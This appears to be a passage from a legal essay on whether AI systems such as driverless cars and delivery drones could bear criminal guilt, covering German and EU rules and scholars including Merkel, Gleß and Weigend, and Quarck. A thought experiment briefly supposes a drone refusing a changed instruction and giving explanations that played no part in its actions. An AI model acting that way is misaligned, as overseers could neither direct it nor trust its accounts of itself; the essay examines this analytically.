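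Beck agrees about the excuse but distinguishes the programmer from the switchman, who can always act lawfully by doing nothing. The programmer has no such option, because the program determines whether the car goes straight on or swerves, and leaving this to chance is also a choice. Beck therefore suggests that a conflict of duties might justify the programmer, a defence that German law has so far recognised only for people who cannot carry out two rescues at once. Frank Peter Schuster, replying to Joerden from the manufacturers' side, also explores justifications of this kind. Wörner denies that the duties conflict even here, and Joerden holds that a program is certainly lawful if it keeps the car on course, as the law would require of a driver.

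Until society has settled the matter, Beck wants courts to acquit in cases of doubt. She would still allow a conviction if the programmer had ranked people by age or ethnic origin, or if more careful work would have made the car brake in time. In the last case, negligence caused the dilemma, and programming the car to minimise deaths does not make up for that.

### The law of 2021

Parliament has since done part of what Merkel asked. Since July 2021 the Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars in approved areas, supervised by a person who can be outside the car. Their accident-avoidance systems must aim to prevent and reduce harm, and must put human life first when some harm is unavoidable. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

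This combines Merkel's ban on ranking people with his preference for damaging property rather than harming people. But the act does not say whether the car should hit one person or four. The duty to reduce harm suggests hitting the one, but the act does not expressly permit a programmer to steer a car at a bystander for that reason. The provision was unchanged as of early 2025.

A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains the same ban. It also forbids ranking the safety of people outside the vehicle below that of the people inside. A manufacturer that followed Merkel's suggestion and put the buyer's safety ahead of everyone else's could not meet that requirement.

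## Whether a machine could itself be guilty

The German and European rules on accident avoidance bind manufacturers, not cars. Merkel's last question in 2017 was whether a court could punish the system itself. In the Deutscher Ethikrat transcript, he grants that the question is a little odd and that most people find it so. But he says that anyone who pursues it arrives at the foundations of punishment and must ask why we punish at all and what in those reasons no longer fits such a system. His wording suggests that he expected something not to fit, but he did not say what.

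The lecture announcements raise the larger question of whether people will have to share autonomy and responsibility with robots. In the Greifswald text, Merkel put both words in quotation marks when he applied them to robots, and the English text he used in Hamburg keeps the marks. Because he ties both to human dignity, a robot that shared them would gain a status as well as become a possible suspect. The guilt principle also rests on dignity, so a machine that could be guilty would presumably have a right not to be punished without guilt.

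### Guilt without the ability to act otherwise

The traditional basis of guilt is that the offender could have acted differently. Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, quote the classic statement of this view, a 1952 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice. According to the judgment, human beings are made for free and responsible moral self-determination and can therefore decide for the law and against wrongdoing.

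In *Willensfreiheit und rechtliche Schuld* (2014, first published in 2008), Merkel considers this basis untenable. He argues that decisions depend on the brain, and that nothing we know suggests an ordinary offender could have decided otherwise with their brain and surroundings in exactly the same state. Some reviewers took him to mean that science had refuted free will. He rejects this reading because he thinks free will is a philosophical problem that brain research cannot solve and to which nobody has a compelling solution.

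The uncertainty is awkward for criminal courts, which must acquit when in doubt. Many German lawyers reply that the law ascribes the ability to act otherwise to every normal adult. Merkel answers that this merely states the problem. A statute requiring courts to treat a possibly insane defendant as sane would be unconstitutional, so he asks what entitles the legislature to presume an ability that nobody can prove.

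He turns to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who denied that responsibility requires an alternative. In one of the cases Merkel discusses, a driver deliberately runs a man over. Someone else secretly controls the car and would have prevented any attempt to brake, but never needs to intervene. The driver could not have avoided the death and still seems responsible for it. Merkel concludes only that a blocked alternative does not excuse the driver if the decision to kill was truly the driver's own.

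Frankfurt thought that a desire is our own if we endorse it on reflection. Merkel objects to this with a science-fiction case. During a brain operation, a Dr Frankenstein reprograms a kind patient into a scoundrel who breaks the law at will and wholeheartedly approves of each offence. Merkel thinks we could hardly hold this patient responsible, but he asks how the patient differs from a person whom nature made a scoundrel.

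He compares this with the real case of a 40-year-old American teacher with no criminal record who, in 2000, developed paedophile urges that he could not control. Surgeons removed a brain tumour the size of an egg, and the urges disappeared. The urges came back when the tumour did, and a second operation ended them again. Most courts would be more willing to excuse this man than one with the same urges and no tumour, but Merkel finds no difference in principle between the disorders in the two men's brains.

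In the 2014 preface, Merkel points to a replacement, responsiveness to norms (normative Ansprechbarkeit), which is roughly the capacity to understand a legal demand and act on it. Peter Noll coined the term, and the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin based his account of responsibility on it. Merkel does not develop the idea in the book. He says hardly anyone had analysed what it contains, how much of it researchers could confirm, or whether it fits the wording of the Criminal Code, and he refers readers to his own first attempt, from 2011.

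Merkel doubts that a general capacity to obey the law is enough to make punishment just. A pianist still has the general ability to play the piano while swimming in a pool, and in the same sense a man who has robbed nobody for forty years is able to refrain from robbery. If he robs someone in the forty-first year, something must have been different that day, and perhaps he could not help it. Merkel therefore asks for a further justification for punishing him, one that is plausible given both how offenders experience their own actions and the tasks that criminal law performs for society. He believes that a reasonable guilt principle can provide this, though it would differ somewhat from the prevailing one.

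### Two delivery drones

The book is about people. Any conclusion about machines is an inference from it, and Merkel might not accept it.

Gleß and Weigend describe a good test case, a drone that has to deliver a parcel before five o'clock and loses points for breaking rules, such as a rule against flying low over hospitals. It learns to choose routes that lose it fewer points. Suppose this drone has no experiences. It keeps to the rule on thousands of flights, then takes a shortcut over a hospital garden and drops its parcel on a patient. Suppose a second drone does the same, but can also explain what the rule is for, acknowledge that saving ten minutes did not justify the danger, and plan differently from then on.

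To be guilty, an offender must first be able to understand the norm. Merkel treats it as undisputed that people act without guilt if they cannot know that what they are doing is forbidden. The first drone registers only a penalty. Gleß and Weigend think the law could perhaps one day accept something like this as enough, if the machine can recognise that conduct is unwanted and rate it negatively for that reason. But a drone penalised for flying over hospitals would not learn from this to avoid hospices. Gleß and Weigend also note that a search engine told not to complete a woman's name with "prostitution" would not readily conclude that "call girl" is forbidden too. The second drone would draw that conclusion, as would today's language models, so a lack of understanding in this practical sense is a weaker objection to machine guilt than it was in 2014.

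The offender must also be able to follow the norm. A machine is in one way easier to judge than a person, because engineers can restore its state before the accident and run it again. If the software is deterministic, the drone will fly over the hospital every time, which proves that it could not have acted otherwise. If the software contains a random element, the drone may sometimes take the longer route, but only by chance. Under the traditional view of guilt, the drone would therefore not be guilty. Merkel would not excuse it on this ground, because he has given up basing guilt on the ability to act otherwise, even for people.

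Engineers can also test responsiveness to norms directly by changing a rule and watching whether the behaviour changes. If they rewarded flights over hospitals, the first drone would seek hospitals out as reliably as it used to avoid them. It responds to points, and the points match the law only because somebody set them that way. The second drone might refuse the new instruction and explain why. This would be better evidence of responsiveness to norms, but the engineers would also have to check whether the reasons it gave had influenced its route, since a machine can produce a good explanation that played no part in what it did.

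Blame is a harder condition for both machines to meet. Merkel wants the ascription of guilt to make sense in light of how offenders experience what they do. Roxin, in *Normative Ansprechbarkeit als Schuldkriterium*, argues that ordinary citizens believe that they and others can shape their lives freely within limits, and that this is a social reality whatever brain research finds. The first drone has no such belief. Schiemann reports a related idea from a recent volume on the guilt principle, that guilt is why offenders may not complain about their punishment. Nobody can wrong a drone that has no experiences, so it has no complaint that guilt would need to answer, and its owner may scrap it without a guilty verdict.

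It is unclear whether the second drone experiences anything, and its fluency does not settle the matter. If it does have experiences, the case of Dr Frankenstein is relevant, because a company deliberately shaped what the drone wants. Merkel suggests that one could repair Frankfurt's theory by not counting desires that somebody else has implanted. On that version, the drone would be as innocent as the surgeon's patient, however sincerely it approved of its own aims. A prosecutor might reply that nobody implanted the specific tendency that led the drone to fly over the hospital. That tendency emerged in training, much as a person's character emerges from genes and upbringing, and the law punishes people for what their characters lead them to do. Merkel's doubts about the tumour case make this reply hard to dismiss, but they do so by weakening the case for human guilt.

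Finally, punishment has to affect the offender. Gleß and Weigend point out that the operator or a fund would pay a drone's fine. Destroying or completely reprogramming the drone outwardly resembles the death penalty, but it does not affect a machine with no will to live as it would affect a person, and the machine does not understand it as a reproach. The second drone could describe the reproach accurately but might not mind it. Engineers might one day build a machine that does mind, but building one in order to punish it would be strange when new software would protect the next patient just as well.

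If these inferences are sound, Merkel's theory removes the most familiar objection to machine guilt, that a program has no free will. The remaining objection, that there may be nobody to blame, is much stronger against the first drone than against the second.

### Can a society make a robot guilty?

Gleß and Weigend also do not base their argument on free will. They accept that people ascribe guilt to one another for social purposes, but they think an offender must at least be able to judge past decisions by ethical standards or, in everyday language, have a good or bad conscience. Nobody can have an ethical dialogue with an agent that cannot answer a reproach, so the state can only protect people from it, as it would from a wild animal. Gleß and Weigend limit this conclusion to the machines of their time and think that later ones might acquire a comparable ability.

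Simmler and Markwalder (2018), in *Guilty Robots?*, reply that conscience and self-reflection are also things people ascribe to each other. Courts rely on the fact that we readily treat adults as making their own choices, and do not inspect a defendant's freedom. For Simmler and Markwalder, a legal person is a bearer of rights and duties to whom society attributes actions and who can disappoint its expectations. Companies already meet this description in most Western legal systems. If people come to see robots in the same way, a guilty robot will be possible, which Simmler and Markwalder consider neither unrealistic nor unlikely.

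This account explains well how the law might change, but it is less helpful for judging whether the change would be right. In 1474 a court in Basel tried a rooster for laying an egg from which a basilisk was supposed to hatch, and had it executed. Gleß and Weigend mention the trial as a curiosity, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks guilt is only a matter of ascription, because the people of Basel did ascribe guilt to the rooster. Simmler and Markwalder insist that ascription is not arbitrary and has to serve the function of criminal law. But the trial may have served a function too, since some historians think such punishments restored a divinely ordained order between people and animals, and few of us would conclude from this that the rooster was guilty.

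Merkel's complaint about lawyers who simply decree that humans are free also applies to robot guilt. A society that ascribes guilt to a robot has to justify this, and if it follows the rule on doubt, uncertainty about the robot's capacities should count in the robot's favour. The comparison with companies does not help much because, according to Gleß and Weigend, a penalty against a company is ultimately meant to reach its owners, whereas a penalty against a robot is meant for the robot itself.

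There is also little sign that the public has started to ascribe guilt to machines. Few of the Swiss students surveyed in 2018 blamed the machine, though people who now talk to machines every day may answer differently. Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, counts Simmler's 2025 book on the subject among the majority of German-language monographs that reject criminal responsibility for AI, both under present law and as a reform.

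### The dispute over electronic persons

Hilgendorf had asked this question in the title of a 2012 essay, *Können Roboter schuldhaft handeln?* (Can robots act with guilt?). Ibold is among those who have since rejected a separate criminal responsibility for AI. Two books from 2025 oppose this majority view. Möllenbeck's *Maschinenstrafrecht* calls for a criminal law for machines. Lasse Ferdinand Quarck, in a prize-winning dissertation from Kiel, wants to punish "strong" AI, meaning AI with human-level abilities, as an electronic person.

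Making a machine a legal person would not settle whether it can be guilty, since German companies are legal persons and still cannot commit crimes. Gleß and Weigend mention a civil-law proposal to treat machines themselves as liable, with a fund set up in advance to pay for the damage. Beck has discussed electronic personhood as a way to bundle the liabilities of the people who make, sell and use a robot. Either arrangement could help an injured patient who does not know whom to sue.

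Quarck, as Spilgies reports him, argues that courts should punish the machine to close the responsibility gap that remains when makers, programmers and users have all taken due care. He considers this gap intolerable because people would lose confidence in the law if such harm brought no response. Spilgies objects that the argument assumes what it has to prove. A machine can damage confidence in a norm only if the public already regards it as someone capable of defying norms, rather than as a device that has malfunctioned. Otherwise the same argument would show that we need to punish small children. Spilgies adds that reparation procedures or technical safeguards might deal with the harm without punishment.

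This objection seems right. Merkel's remark that people need a culprit does not support Quarck either, since Merkel limited it to deaths in which a human being had certainly failed.

Quarck's account also faces a problem about free will. He holds that guilt requires at least the possibility of freedom, which a machine known to be determined would lack. He therefore postulates, in a footnote, that autonomous robots are not determined. Spilgies finds it surprising that people could build into a robot a freedom they cannot demonstrate in themselves, and remarks that if the robot's freedom were certain, nobody would need to ascribe it. Quarck could avoid the postulate by basing guilt on responsiveness to norms, as Merkel does for people, but he would still have to explain why blaming the machine is fair.

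Spilgies's broader criticism is that Quarck changes his account of guilt as the argument requires. Quarck sometimes treats intelligence, intention and guilt as inner facts that an observer can get wrong, and sometimes as a status that society confers. He needs inner facts to exclude a simple chatbot whose users merely imagine that it understands them, but he also needs social status because he cannot show that even an advanced machine has the inner facts. If real experience matters, the second drone's excellent explanations are only evidence of it, and perhaps poor evidence. If social recognition is enough, a drone with a pleasant voice might become guilty before a more capable one without a voice.

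Spilgies also criticizes Quarck for overlooking that, in present social practice, only a human being can be guilty, because guilt presupposes someone whom others regard as an equal. This description is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the practice must stay as it is.

### Would a guilty machine shield its makers?

Gleß and Weigend note that even an imperfect form of machine responsibility might relieve the human in the background of responsibility. German law often stops attributing a harm to an earlier contributor once somebody else has freely and deliberately caused it. For example, someone who innocently lends a friend a car is not normally responsible for the killing if the friend then deliberately runs a person over. A manufacturer could try to argue that its drone played the same role as the friend. If this succeeded, the manufacturer would lose one drone and its managers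 would avoid prosecution.

The reply is that one culprit's guilt does not rule out another's. Several people can answer for the same harm, as the managers did in the leather spray case. Merkel makes a similar point about Frankfurt's driver. The driver might plead that the death was unavoidable because the other man stood ready to prevent any braking, and the other man might plead that he never had to do anything. Merkel says the right solution must not let two villains exonerate each other. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer and its drone should not be able to exonerate each other either. Quarck's proposal is also designed for cases in which the humans took due care, so in theory it would not let any guilty person go free.

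In practice, it is often difficult to establish whether the makers took due care, and once a machine is on trial, prosecutors might be tempted not to pursue them. Parliament could guard against this by providing that a machine's conviction never reduces anyone else's duties, but the conviction would then achieve very little. The court could punish careless makers without it. If the makers had been careful, the injured patient would obtain a judgment only against a drone, which its owner could quickly replace.
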